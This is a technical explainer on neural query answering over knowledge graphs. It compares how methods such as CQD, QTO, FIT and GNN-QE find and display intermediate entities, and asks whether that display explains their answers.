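# Explaining neural query answering over knowledge graphs: what intermediate predictions reveal and what stays unexplained

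## Knowledge graphs, logical queries and learned link predictors

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, films, proteins or countries, and each labelled arrow between two nodes represents a relation. Each fact can be written as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, (Hinton, university, UofT) means that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton works at the University of Toronto. In logical notation, the same fact is university(Hinton, UofT). Freebase and Wikidata are large general-purpose knowledge graphs, and others hold biomedical knowledge or serve search engines. Neural query answering methods answer questions over such graphs when some of the necessary facts are missing. A learned model estimates the missing facts, and the system combines those estimates according to the logic of the question. Many such systems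 can also display the entities they passed through on the way to an answer, but it is less clear whether this display amounts to an explanation.

Knowledge graphs usually lack many facts. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites counts showing that Freebase lacks a place of birth for 93.8% of people and a nationality for 78.5%. Nearly everyone has a nationality, so a relation's absence from the graph is poor evidence that it doesn't hold. An ordinary database lookup cannot distinguish missing facts from false ones, and it loses more answers with each additional step through the graph that a question requires.

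Query answering systems estimate missing links when a query needs them, instead of predicting every missing fact in advance and then querying the completed graph. Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors*, reject completing the graph first as intractable because the result would be far too dense. A rough count supports this. FB15k-237, an extract from Freebase and one of the field's two standard test graphs, has 14,505 entities and 237 relation types. That allows almost 50 billion triples, of which about 310,000 are recorded.

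### Building a query

Suppose someone wants to know which universities employ Turing Award winners whose field is deep learning, an example from Ren and colleagues' survey. The question names two entities, the Turing Award and deep learning. These are its anchors, the points from which answering starts. It also involves a person whom it does not name, V, and a university, U, which is the target. Each condition in the question becomes an atom, a single relation with two places to fill:

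- win(TuringAward, V): V won the Turing Award.
- field(DeepLearning, V): V works on deep learning.
- university(V, U): V works at U.

The symbol ∧ ("and") joins the atoms, and ∃ ("there exists") introduces the unnamed person. The full query asks for every U such that

∃V: win(TuringAward, V) ∧ field(DeepLearning, V) ∧ university(V, U).

V is an intermediate variable. The query requires that one and the same person meet all three conditions, but it does not ask who that person is. A concrete choice that supports a given answer is a witness: Hinton is a witness for the University of Toronto. (The award comes first in win(TuringAward, V), against the order of the English sentence, because benchmark builders give every relation an inverse so that an atom can start from either end.)

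The usual set of operators also includes "or", written ∨, and "not", written ¬. Arakelyan and colleagues illustrate "or" with a medical question: which drugs D interact with proteins associated with disease t₁ or disease t₂? This is written ∃P: interacts(D, P) ∧ (assoc(P, t₁) ∨ assoc(P, t₂)). Their system splits such a query into two queries that contain only "and", one for each disease, and then merges the scores. For "not", Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, use the example of presidents of European countries that have never hosted the World Cup. The answering procedure finds the countries that have hosted it, takes every other entity in the graph, and intersects that set with the countries of Europe. If the triple for one host country is missing, a lookup wrongly returns that country's president, whereas in a query without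 "not" a missing triple can only remove answers.

Most systems handle only some of the queries that these operators can express. A query must have at least one anchor, a single target variable and a named relation in every atom, and its conditions must not form a cycle. Ren and Leskovec leave out "for all" because, they argue, no entity in a real graph connects to all the others.

### The shorthand for query shapes

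Benchmarks sort queries by shape, and each shape has a short code. In these codes, p stands for projection (a step along one relation), i for intersection (several conditions that the same entity must meet), u for union and n for negation. Digits give the number of steps or branches, and the code lists the operations in order from the anchors to the target. In the table below, a₁ and a₂ are anchors, r₁ to r₃ are relations, V is an intermediate variable and T is the target.

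| Shape | Logical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | r₁(a₁, T) | Which films were shot in New York? |
| 2p | ∃V: r₁(a₁, V) ∧ r₂(V, T) | Which drugs interact with proteins associated with a given disease? |
| 2i | r₁(a₁, T) ∧ r₂(a₂, T) | Which drugs treat diabetes and harm the kidneys? |
| pi | ∃V: r₁(a₁, V) ∧ r₂(V, T) ∧ r₃(a₂, T) | Which Canadian universities employ a Turing Award winner? |
| ip | ∃V: r₁(a₁, V) ∧ r₂(a₂, V) ∧ r₃(V, T) | Which actors appeared in a film shot in New York and sold on Blu-ray? |
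| 2u | r₁(a₁, T) ∨ r₂(a₂, T) | Which films came out in Norway or credit a make-up artist? |
| up | ∃V: (r₁(a₁, V) ∨ r₂(a₂, V)) ∧ r₃(V, T) | Which drugs interact with proteins associated with either of two diseases? |
| 2in | r₁(a₁, T) ∧ ¬r₂(a₂, T) | Which European countries have never held the World Cup? |
| inp | ∃V: r₁(a₁, V) ∧ ¬r₂(a₂, V) ∧ r₃(V, T) | Who are the presidents of those countries? |

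The shape 3p adds a third step to 2p, 3i adds a third condition to 2i, and 3in is a 3i query with one condition negated. The Turing Award query is an ip query. Some recent papers write out the counts, using 1p2i for pi, 2i1p for ip and 2u1p for up.

Two further shapes add a negation to pi. In pin, the single-step condition is negated, as in "Which universities outside Canada employ a Turing Award winner?" In pni, the two-step branch is negated, and the answers depend on how the query is read. With ∃ in front of the whole formula, the answers are Canadian universities where at least one Turing Award winner does not work, which is true of practically any university. In the standard benchmark, the answers are instead Canadian universities where no Turing Award winner works. *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (2023) identifies this as a "for all" reading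 and recomputes the answers under the "exists" reading. The difference also matters for explanation, because no single person can be a witness that no Turing Award winner works at a university.

Queries of the shapes 1p, 2i, 3i, 2u, 2in and 3in also have no intermediate variable. For example, if a query asks for a drug that treats diabetes and harms the kidneys, the list of intermediate entities would be empty, however well the system worked.

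### Easy answers, hard answers and hidden edges

Ren and colleagues define easy answers as those that both the incomplete graph and the complete graph support, and hard answers as those that only the complete graph supports. In the Turing Award example, the University of Toronto is an easy answer because a lookup on the incomplete graph returns it by way of Hinton. The Université de Montréal (UdeM), where Yoshua Bengio works, and New York University (NYU), where Yann LeCun works, are also correct, but they are hard answers because the incomplete graph lacks at least one link on the way to each of them.

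Nobody has the complete graph, so benchmark builders use an existing graph in its place, hide some of its edges at random and treat those as the missing facts. Ren and Leskovec build three nested graphs this way. For FB15k-237, the training graph has 272,115 edges, the validation graph adds 17,526 and the test graph adds another 20,438. A test query's hard answers are those that hold in the test graph but not in the validation graph. To generate a query, their program starts from an answer entity and works backwards to the anchors, filling in relations as it goes. They then discard queries that have no hard answer or more than 100 answers.

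A hard answer needs at least one predicted link, and in practice it seldom needs more. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced each answer back to its anchors by the route with the fewest missing links. Of the hard answers to ip queries on FB15k-237, 96.7% needed just one prediction and 0.1% needed all three. Across the query shapes that can require several predictions, 86.8% to 98.3% of answers needed only one. Papers usually report averages, which obscure how much better systems score when only one link is missing. On 3p queries, the seven systems they tested averaged 7.8 to 15.8 (on a 0–100 scale, described below) when one link was missing, and 1.8 to 5.0 when all three were. Gregucci and colleagues also built harder versions of the benchmarks, marked "+H", in which each level of difficulty has equal weight.

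Because of this imbalance, a display of intermediate entities for a typical benchmark query may look like long inference when most of it is retrieval. The answer usually depends on one or two facts that anyone can look up and one link that a model had to predict. *Counting Still Counts* (2025) raises a related doubt. The paper reports no known earlier systematic check on whether neural methods beat query relaxation, a non-neural technique that loosens the conditions a graph cannot meet.

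### Ranking measures

Query answering systems rank all entities, and evaluators check how high the correct ones are placed. Suppose a system ranks the candidates for the Turing Award query in this order: Toronto, UdeM, Stanford, Amsterdam, NYU. The two hard answers, UdeM and NYU, are second and fifth. The usual "filtered" procedure removes all other correct answers before computing the rank of each hard answer, so that UdeM is not penalized for being below Toronto, which is also correct. UdeM then has rank 1, and NYU has rank 3, behind Stanford and Amsterdam.

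The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by each correct answer's rank. If two correct answers rank first and third, the MRR is (1/1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.667, which papers usually print as 66.7. Hits@k is the share of correct answers ranked in the top k, so in this example Hits@1 is 50% and Hits@3 is 100%. With many queries, Gregucci and colleagues average within each query first and then across queries, so a query with fifty answers counts as much as a query with one. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Falling from first to second place lowers an answer's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from fiftieth to hundredth lowers it by 0.01.

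A system can score well for trivial reasons. In their review chapter *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries*, Cochez, Alivanistos and colleagues (2023) describe a test on 3i queries in which naive sampling would have let a system reach a Hits@10 of 0.93 by always naming the ten most popular answers. They also warn that the graph behind the test is incomplete, so evaluators may count a true answer as an error.

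MRR and Hits@k evaluate only the target, which leaves another kind of gap that is more important for explanation. Ren and colleagues include an invented ranking of person–university pairs for the Turing Award query, whose third row pairs Max Welling with the University of Toronto. Toronto is a correct answer, but Welling is the wrong person. The system would get full credit for Toronto under both measures whether or not the person was correct.

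### What a link predictor takes in and returns

A link predictor guesses missing facts. It takes in a triple, such as (LeCun, field, deep learning), whether or not the triple is in the graph. It looks up each part's embedding, a vector of numbers learned from the stored triples, and returns a score for how likely the triple is to be true. The scoring formula differs from model to model. Given an atom with an open place, such as field(DeepLearning, V), the predictor scores every entity in that place, so on FB15k-237 it returns 14,505 scores. It does not return a supporting fact, a path through the graph or a rule to explain them.

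A query with several atoms needs a way to combine their scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a t-norm does the work of "and". The two most common are

- the product t-norm, x · y;
- the minimum t-norm, min(x, y).

Each t-norm has a matching operation for "or", called a t-conorm. For the product t-norm it is x + y − x · y, and for the minimum it is max(x, y). Both follow from the rule that "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)", with 1 − x as the score of "not x".

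Whether scores are combined by product or by minimum can change which answer ranks first. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two conditions, and candidate B scores 0.5 on both. The product ranks A first, 0.36 to 0.25, while the minimum ranks B first, 0.5 to 0.4. The choice also affects what an explanation should report. Under the minimum, A's score depends only on its weaker condition, so raising the other from 0.9 to 1 would make no difference. Under the product, changing either condition's score changes the result unless the other score is zero.

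These functions have no learned parameters. Continuous Query Decomposition (CQD), a method by Arakelyan and colleagues, trains a predictor on single links and has no trainable part for the logic. A reader who has the atom scores for a chosen witness can therefore recompute the combined score by hand, but this calculation does not show how the predictor produced the atom scores.

### Three things an explanation might explain

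Someone who asks why a system ranked NYU highly may want to know which intermediate entities it found, such as LeCun. Arakelyan and colleagues had this kind of explanation in mind when they argued that CQD is more explainable than earlier neural models because its intermediate results show how it reached an answer.

A user who has an answer may still ask which part of the query mattered. *CQD-SHAP* (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025) gives the example of a system that lists insulin among the drugs that treat diabetes and harm the kidneys. The user needs to know whether insulin ranks highly because the graph records it as a diabetes drug or because the predictor wrongly connects it with kidney damage. This is a 2i query, so it has no intermediate entities to inspect.

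Neither "LeCun" nor "the field condition mattered most" explains why the predictor gave a particular link a high score, such as what in the training data led it to connect LeCun with deep learning. The reason might be stored facts about him, a path that joins him to the field through colleagues, or a general rule. The score might also depend on something irrelevant, such as how often an entity occurs in the graph.

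Each of these explanations can fail in two ways. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the model's output. A witness is valid if it meets all of the query's conditions in the fuller graph kept for testing. Either property can hold without the other. If a system scored Toronto by way of Welling and reports Welling, the report is faithful but the witness is invalid, which is useful to someone looking for the system's errors. A system like Ren and Leskovec's instead turns the whole query into one vector and ranks universities by their distance from it. Ren and Leskovec count it as an advantage that their method need not model intermediate entities. If a second program then searches the graph for a person who fits and prints "LeCun", the witness is valid, but it may have played no part in the ranking. Checks against a test graph can establish only validity, and only as far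 as that graph is complete.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the output changes. Evidence, which can be a training fact, a path or an atom of the query, is necessary if removing it spoils the prediction and sufficient if it is enough to produce the prediction. If either of two stored facts about LeCun would have been enough for the predictor to place him in deep learning, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. In a query whose conditions are joined by "and", each condition may be necessary while none is sufficient. Studies differ on the threshold or measure they use to decide whether a prediction is spoiled or evidence is enough. Abbasi and Heindorf, who extended the two notions from single links to the atoms of a query, measure the change in MRR and count any fall as a sign of necessity.

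### The state of the field in 2023

At the end of their 2023 chapter, Cochez and colleagues saw great potential for explanation but described only partial success so far. They credited CQD, MPQE and StarQE with showing which nodes in the graph seem relevant to an answer, but wrote that no work at the time showed why a system treated those nodes as relevant. This was because some systems rely on a link predictor that is itself hard to explain. Others learn from large sets of example queries, so an explanation would consist of all the training queries, which are too many for a person to take in.

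The verdict carries some weight because all four people who wrote the CQD paper are among the chapter's nine authors. In 2020 they wrote that intermediate results could be used to explain any given answer. Three years later, they and their co-authors claimed only that these results show which nodes seem relevant.

Research on explaining single predicted links was further along than research on explaining query answers. Kelpie, published in 2022, looks for the training facts that are necessary or sufficient for one predicted link. Abbasi and Heindorf list it among several such methods and note that none applies directly to a query with several steps, where one prediction can depend on the result of another. They knew of no earlier work that had directly tried to explain the answers to complex queries over knowledge graphs.

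## How search methods find the entities in the middle of a query

Several query answering systems find their intermediate entities by search. They place candidate entities in the unnamed positions of a query, score each link with a pretrained link predictor, and look for the combination with the highest overall score. That score determines the answer's rank, so the intermediate entities the system reports are ones it used to rank the answer. The choice of entities depends on the link predictor, but also on how much of the graph the program searches, how it combines the scores, and whether the scores of different relations are on the same scale.

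### Beam search in CQD

CQD, the method by Arakelyan and colleagues, treats answering a query as a maximization problem. Take the query for drugs D that interact with a protein P associated with disease t, or ∃P: assoc(t, P) ∧ interacts(P, D). CQD looks for the protein p and drug d that make

φ(assoc(t, p)) ⊤ φ(interacts(p, d))

as large as possible, where φ is the link predictor's score for an atom and ⊤ is the t-norm.

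Trying every combination is expensive. With the 14,505 entities of FB15k-237, this query allows about 210 million pairs, and one more intermediate variable raises the count to about 3 trillion. The version called CQD-Beam therefore uses a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number k of candidates at each step:

1. Score every entity as P in assoc(t, P) and keep the k best.
2. For each of those k proteins, score every entity as D in interacts(P, D) and keep the k best, which leaves at most k² protein–drug pairs.
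3. Combine the two scores of each pair with the t-norm and rank the drugs.

Arakelyan and colleagues chose k, from 4 to 256, by testing on held-out queries. They chose between the product and minimum t-norms in the same way, separately for each query shape. They compared settings by the accuracy of the answers, so the tuning did not favour settings that find better intermediate entities.

Their example of a successful explanation asks for the genres of films in which the actor Martin Lawrence appeared, ∃M: perform(MartinLawrence, M) ∧ genre(M, G). Seven genres are correct, including drama, comedy and crime fiction. CQD-Beam put correct genres in the first seven places, and every film it displayed for M was one of Lawrence's. A user who doubts an answer can thus look at a row of the display, see which film led to which genre, and check both. These results come close to showing that the witnesses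 are valid, though validity also requires each film to belong to the genre beside it. (In the paper's other example, about Thomas Aquinas, the answers are right but the intermediate country is wrong.)

### A continuous version without named entities

The link predictor's formula works with any vector of the right length, even one that doesn't belong to an entity. This lets CQD-CO, the continuous version of CQD, assign a vector to P and another to D, then adjust both in small steps that raise the query's score. It usually settles within 300 steps, with a limit of 1,000. It then keeps the vector for P, replaces D's vector with each entity's embedding in turn, and ranks the entities by score.

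The final vector for P need not match any protein. Arakelyan and colleagues call such a vector a virtual entity. A program could print the name of the nearest real protein, but that protein might score differently from the vector, so naming it would not explain the ranking. CQD-CO also uses the same vector for P to score every candidate drug, so it cannot show that one drug ranks highly because of one protein and a second drug because of another.

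CQD-CO is usually less accurate too, especially on chains. On FB15k, an older and easier extract from Freebase, its Hits@3 was 45.4% on 2p queries and 19.1% on 3p queries, compared with 77.9% and 57.7% for CQD-Beam. But CQD-Beam, the version with readable intermediate entities, is not always better at finding answers. On the ip queries of FB15k-237, it scored 12.9% and CQD-CO scored 14.6%.

### Exact search in QTO

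Beam search can discard the best intermediate entity before evaluating the rest of the query. *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) introduced QTO, a method that finds the exact best-scoring combination of entities for many queries without using a beam.

QTO computes the link scores in advance. For each relation r, it fills a matrix whose entry r(a, b) is the score of the link from entity a to entity b. This comes close to completing the graph before querying it, which the CQD paper had rejected as intractable. QTO makes it feasible by setting very small scores to zero. On FB15k-237, only 1% of the entries remain nonzero, and the computation took 7 minutes on one graphics processor. On NELL995, a graph with 63,361 entities, it took 7 hours, and Bai and colleagues list scaling to larger graphs as a limitation.

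QTO turns the predictor's raw score f(a, b) into a number between 0 and 1 in two steps. First it computes

r̂(a, b) = N · exp(f(a, b)) / Σₑ exp(f(a, e)),

where the sum runs over all entities e. The fraction divides a total of 1 among all possible objects of the relation. N is the number of objects that the training graph records for a and r, or 1 if it records none. Without N, an actor with twenty films could give each film only about 0.05, even if the predictor was sure of all of them.

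If the graph contains the link, QTO then sets its score to exactly 1. Otherwise the score is r̂(a, b), capped at 0.9999 so that a predicted link never counts as certain. On FB15k-237, average scores were far below this cap, at 0.19 for true links that the benchmark builders had hidden and 0.00001 for false links. At 0.19 per predicted link, a witness with one stored and one predicted link scores 0.19 under the product, and a witness with two predicted links scores 0.036. Scoring stored links at 1 therefore steers QTO's explanations towards facts that a user can look up.

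**The forward pass.** QTO works from the anchors towards the target and records, for each variable and each entity, the best score that any choice of earlier entities can achieve. In the drug example, the best score for protein p is just the matrix entry:

T(p) = assoc(t, p).

For drug d, QTO tries every protein and takes the maximum:

T(d) = maxₚ T(p) · interacts(p, d).

QTO multiplies the scores of branches joined by "and", entity by entity, and combines the scores of branches joined by "or" with the matching t-conorm. For a negated link, it uses 1 − r(a, b) instead of r(a, b).

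QTO can rank the drugs with the forward pass alone. To explain one of them, it runs a backward pass, which looks up the protein that produced the maximum in T(d). In longer queries, it repeats this step back to the anchors. QTO can explain any drug, even one that ranks low, whereas CQD-Beam can explain only answers that remain in its beam. Bai and colleagues give the example of a query for films featuring a woman who won an award for the film *8 Women*. QTO returns Catherine Deneuve as the woman for *Dancer in the Dark* and Isabelle Huppert for *Amour*. It also returns Huppert for *I Heart Huckabees*, which it ranked only 467th.

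### The optimality theorem

Bai and colleagues prove that the forward pass finds the highest score any assignment of entities can give the query, and that the backward pass returns an assignment with that score. They prove this by induction, starting at the anchors.

Next to an anchor, the score is a single matrix entry, so there is nothing to choose. Suppose the recorded maxima are correct for every smaller part of the query. If two branches meet at entity e, they share no other variable, so the best choice in one branch does not restrict the other. Since a product of non-negative numbers never falls when one of them rises, multiplying the two maxima gives the maximum for the combined branches. If a relation leads from p to d, the best total with p fixed is T(p) · r(p, d), because the score of the link from p to d does not depend on the entities chosen before p. The largest of these totals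 over all p is therefore the maximum for d. The backward pass selects a p that attains this maximum and, by the induction assumption, can also recover the best choices for everything before p.

This argument relies only on the t-norm never decreasing when its inputs increase, so it would also work for the minimum, although QTO uses the product.

The theorem guarantees that QTO finds the witness with the highest score under the matrix, but that witness may be false. When Bai and colleagues checked QTO's witnesses against the full graph, most but not all were valid. Several witnesses can also tie for the highest score. If Lawrence appears in several recorded comedies, each of them gives "comedy" a score of 1 · 1 = 1, and QTO displays one of them arbitrarily.

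For queries without negation, the stored-facts rule also ensures that every easy answer scores exactly 1 and every other entity scores less. CQD has no such rule, and its Hits@1 on easy answers from FB15k-237 averaged 45.7%, against 100% for QTO. Bai and colleagues blame CQD's approximate search, but this can't be the whole reason, because CQD reached only 78.2% on 1p queries and 54.9% on 2i queries, which have no intermediate variable to search for.

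The proof depends on the query having the shape of a tree, with branches that meet at one entity and share nothing else. If the conditions form a cycle, a choice in one branch restricts the choices in another, and the separate maxima may be incompatible. QTO cannot handle cyclic queries or queries with more than one answer variable.

### One drug, three candidate proteins

A small example shows how much the search and the t-norm matter. Suppose a system is scoring drug d for disease t, and three proteins could connect them:

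| Protein | assoc(t, P) | interacts(P, d) | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| P2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| P3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

A beam search with k = 2 first ranks the proteins by their assoc scores, keeps P1 and P2, and drops P3. With the product, it reports P2 and gives the drug a score of 0.36. Exact search with the product reports P3 and a score of 0.45. Exact search with the minimum reports P2 and a score of 0.6, because P2's lowest link score is higher than that of any other protein. If the beam keeps only one protein, the system reports P1.

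The same six link scores can therefore produce any of the three proteins as the explanation. Each explanation would be faithful, since the protein shown did determine the drug's score in that system. But a user who sees "P2" cannot tell whether P2 was the best candidate or the search had discarded a better one. The choice of method can also change how drugs rank. A competing drug with a score of 0.40 would beat d under the beam search with the product, but not under the exact search.

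### Why atom scores must be comparable

If the link predictor had produced the square of each assoc score (0.81, 0.36 and 0.25 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5), the proteins would rank in the same order, so MRR and Hits@k on single-link queries would not change. But exact search with the product would now give P1 0.243, P2 0.216 and P3 0.225, and P1 would replace P3 as the witness. Xiao and Cao identify this as a general problem in *Complex Logical Query Answering by Calibrating Knowledge Graph Completion Models*. Developers judge link predictors by how well they rank, which doesn't ensure that the score values are meaningful. Calibration adjusts those values so that, for instance, 0.6 represents about the same confidence for one relation as for another.

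QTO's calibration formula gives many true links low scores. If a true but unrecorded link scores 0.19, its negation scores 0.81, so a "not" does little to exclude the linked entity. For queries with negation, Bai and colleagues multiply every score in the matrix by a constant and cap the results at 1. The constant is 3 for FB15k-237 and 6 for the other two graphs they tested. The same predicted link in FB15k-237 can therefore score 0.19 in the explanation of one query and 0.57 in the explanation of another that contains a "not".

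Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering*, instead learn the adjustment from example queries. They illustrate the problem with a query for Germans who produced the music for the film *Constantine*, using made-up scores. The actor Sam Shepard gets 1.2 for being German and 7.4 for the music, while the composer Klaus Badelt gets 0.5 and 8.9. The minimum is the score for being German in both cases, so Shepard ranks first. The music scores are on a higher scale, so they don't affect the ranking, although the music is what distinguishes Badelt.

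Their system, CQD-A, replaces each score s with

s · (1 + α) + β,

where a small trainable component computes α and β. This worked best when the component used only the embedding of the relation, so that each relation had its own correction. The link predictor itself stays frozen. As long as 1 + α is positive, the correction keeps the order of candidates within a relation and changes only how strongly that relation counts against the others. The system can still show its intermediate entities, but a different one may win.

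On FB15k-237, CQD-A raised the average MRR on queries without negation from CQD-Beam's 22.3 to 25.7. Retraining the entire predictor on complex queries worked much worse, reaching an MRR of 22.8 on 2i queries against CQD-A's 34.5. Arakelyan and colleagues suspect that the extra training overwrote what the predictor had learned about single links. They trained the correction on the shapes 2i, 3i, 2in and 3in because these have no intermediate variables and are quick to process. This training therefore gave no feedback on intermediate entities, so any improvement in CQD-A's witnesses would be a side effect of better answers.

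Learning a correction requires example queries. *Training-free score calibration for complex query decomposition* (Ott, Chekol and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a calibration that needs no training.

Results in *Counting Still Counts* suggest that no single scale suits every graph. The paper tested CQD and QTO on the harder "+H" benchmarks. One of these, ICEWS18+H, is a graph of events whose test queries concern later events than the training data. The table gives MRR.

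| Benchmark | 1p: CQD | 1p: QTO | 2i: CQD | 2i: QTO | 3p: CQD | 3p: QTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k237+H | 46.7 | 46.7 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| NELL995+H | 60.4 | 60.3 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| ICEWS18+H | 16.6 | 16.6 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The two systems perform almost equally on single links. On 3p queries, which have two intermediate variables, QTO does better on two of the three graphs. CQD does better on two graphs for 2i queries. These have no intermediate variables, so the differences must come from how the systems scale and combine scores. The stored-facts rule may be part of the reason. In QTO, a correct answer that needs two predicted links might score 0.19 · 0.19 = 0.036, while a wrong answer with one stored link and a weak prediction of 0.05 scores 1 · 0.05 = 0.05. The rule favours explanations that can be checked, but it could also rank wrong answers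 supported by one stored fact above correct answers.

### Cycles and shared variables in FIT

Suppose a query asks for people (X) who graduated from a Japanese university (U) and now teach at the same university. The conditions graduate(U, X) and faculty(U, X) join the same two variables, so the query is not a tree. A method that handles only trees has to approximate it by replacing U with two separate variables, which yields people who graduated from one Japanese university and teach at a possibly different one. It might display Kyoto University for the degree and Osaka University for the job. Even if both links were true, they would not show that the person satisfies the original query.

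*Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors*, which uses this example, introduces FIT (Fuzzy Inference with Truth values), which keeps U as one variable. Like QTO, FIT stores link scores in matrices and keeps a score for every entity at every variable. It simplifies the query step by step, each time removing an anchor or a variable at the end of a branch and passing the scores on to the neighbouring variable. When only a cycle remains, FIT picks a variable on the cycle and tries its plausible candidates one by one, treating each as if it were an anchor. It can then solve the rest of the query as before. The candidate that gives the best score is a consistent choice across every condition that mentions the variable, because it stayed fixed while the rest was solved.

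On a complete graph, the computation needed to answer the usual tree-shaped queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But answering arbitrary queries with "and", "or", "not" and "there exists" is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

On ten new query shapes, most of which are not trees, FIT had an average MRR of 23.9 on FB15k-237, compared with 21.8 for QTO and 16.3 for CQD. On triangle-shaped queries, FIT led QTO by only about one point (39.4 to 38.3). QTO's tree approximation evidently has little effect on the ranking there, even though the intermediate entities for an answer may be inconsistent with each other.

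FIT also makes visible a choice that QTO and CQD build in. Both treat "there exists a protein" as "take the best protein", so that one witness accounts for the whole score. FIT's definitions allow other t-conorms in place of the maximum. With the product t-norm and its matching t-conorm, the three proteins in the earlier example would jointly give the drug a score of

1 − (1 − 0.27)(1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.74.

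All three contribute to this number. Reporting only P3, the largest contributor, would leave out much of what determined the drug's rank.

### Search methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods change which facts count as certain, which candidates the search considers and what the user can ask for. *Extending Complex Logical Queries on Uncertain Knowledge Graphs* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs in which the knowledge is uncertain. QTO's rule of scoring every recorded fact as 1 does not suit these graphs, because some recorded facts have low confidence. Without that rule, a witness made up entirely of recorded facts could reasonably score lower than one that includes a strong prediction.

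*Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) introduces SCORE, a method that lets users influence how entities in the middle of a query are scored. Someone looking for drugs that treat diseases with headache as a symptom can specify that the disease should be like migraine and cluster headache and unlike asthma. SCORE measures how similar each entity's embedding is to those of the examples. After the underlying system (such as QTO) has scored the diseases, SCORE adjusts their scores, and the system then uses the adjusted scores to find the drugs. SCORE adjusts the scores on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), because multiplying them by several small similarities would push many of them towards zero.

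Such a preference can change which entity is the witness. If the user's examples raised the log-odds of P2's assoc score by 1 in the protein example, the score would go from 0.6 to 0.80. P2's product would then be 0.48, enough to overtake P3 in an exact search. SCORE's adjustment adds one term for the preferred examples and one for the unwanted ones, so a user can see how much each group moved a score. An explanation that showed only P2 would hide that the user's preference had made it the witness.

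Exact search over large graphs still takes a lot of computation, so some methods narrow the list of candidates first. NLISA, a 2025 method, uses neural scores to shorten each variable's list before searching. Fei, Yin and colleagues (2026) build on NLISA in *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries*, and report that NLISA is usually less accurate than FIT. Pruning also has the same weakness as beam search, because an entity removed from the list cannot become a witness.

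Their own method, NS3, answers queries with several answer variables. An investigator might ask for pairs of people in which the first has a record of fraud and the second did business with the first. Most systems rank the candidates for each position separately, which loses the connection between them. If the correct pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4), the separate lists are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and these fit the wrong pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) just as well. NS3 ranks whole pairs or triples in three stages:

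1. For each answer variable, it treats the other answer variables as intermediate ones and scores every candidate. An entity that fails here cannot be part of any correct tuple.
2. It keeps the best candidates for two variables and merges the variables into one, whose possible values are pairs.
3. It searches the simplified query, merging further variables if necessary, until it has a ranking of complete tuples.

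A budget B limits the number of entity pairs to about 2B. NS3 divides this budget according to how many plausible candidates each variable has, which it estimates by adding up the candidates' scores. For FB15k-237, B is 4,000. If NS3 estimated 10 candidates for one variable and 40 for the other, it would keep the top 45 entities for the first and the top 179 for the second, which gives about 8,000 of the 210 million possible pairs.

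On queries with two or three answer variables, NS3 placed 17.6% of correct tuples in the top ten on FB15k-237, compared with 6.4% for FIT, which ranks each variable separately. On FB15k the figures were 47.2% and 14.1%. NS3 matters for explanation because a user can turn an intermediate variable into an answer variable. If the Turing Award query asked for pairs of a person and a university, a system would no longer get credit for reaching Toronto through Max Welling, because (Welling, Toronto) is a wrong answer. However, NS3 gives every tuple outside its budget a score of zero, so a low rank for the correct pair may only mean that one of its members was excluded at the start.

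## How neural query encoders and soft sets expose intermediate nodes

Search methods such as CQD-Beam and QTO explain an answer by naming one entity for each unnamed position in the query. Many other systems don't choose a single entity. Some keep a score for every entity at each step, and others represent the step as a vector, a region or a probability distribution. All of them can yield a list of entities for the query's intermediate positions. If the system keeps scores, the list shows the scores that the next step uses. If it keeps only a vector, someone has to make the list afterwards, and the calculation doesn't use it.

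### A score for every entity in GNN-QE

*Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) introduced GNN-QE, which represents each variable as a fuzzy set, where each entity has a degree of membership between 0 and 1.

One of their test queries asks which institutions study the industry of the shipbuilder Harland & Wolff, or ∃I: industry(HarlandWolff, I) ∧ studies(U, I). GNN-QE follows each relation with a graph neural network, a model that gives every node of a graph a vector and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. The query runs as follows:

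1. The starting set gives Harland & Wolff a score of 1 and every other entity 0.
2. Each entity v receives the vector xᵥ · q, where xᵥ is its score and q is a learned vector for the relation "industry". Only Harland & Wolff starts with anything other than zeros.
3. In four rounds, each entity collects messages along its incoming edges. A message is the neighbour's vector, multiplied number by number with a vector that depends on the edge's relation and on q.
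4. A small network turns each entity's final vector into a score between 0 and 1. These scores are the fuzzy set for I.
5. The same network then follows "studies" backwards from industries to institutions. This time, every entity starts with the vector for that relation scaled by its score from step 4, so a likely industry sends out a stronger signal than an unlikely one.

Where branches of a query meet, GNN-QE combines their scores entity by entity with the product t-norm and its matching operations.

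For each variable, Zhu and colleagues list up to three entities that the stored graph supports and up to six others with a score of at least 0.1. They also randomly pick a valid witness that leads to a hard answer and report the rank of each of its entities.

| Variable | Supported by stored facts | Other entities listed | Valid choice and its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
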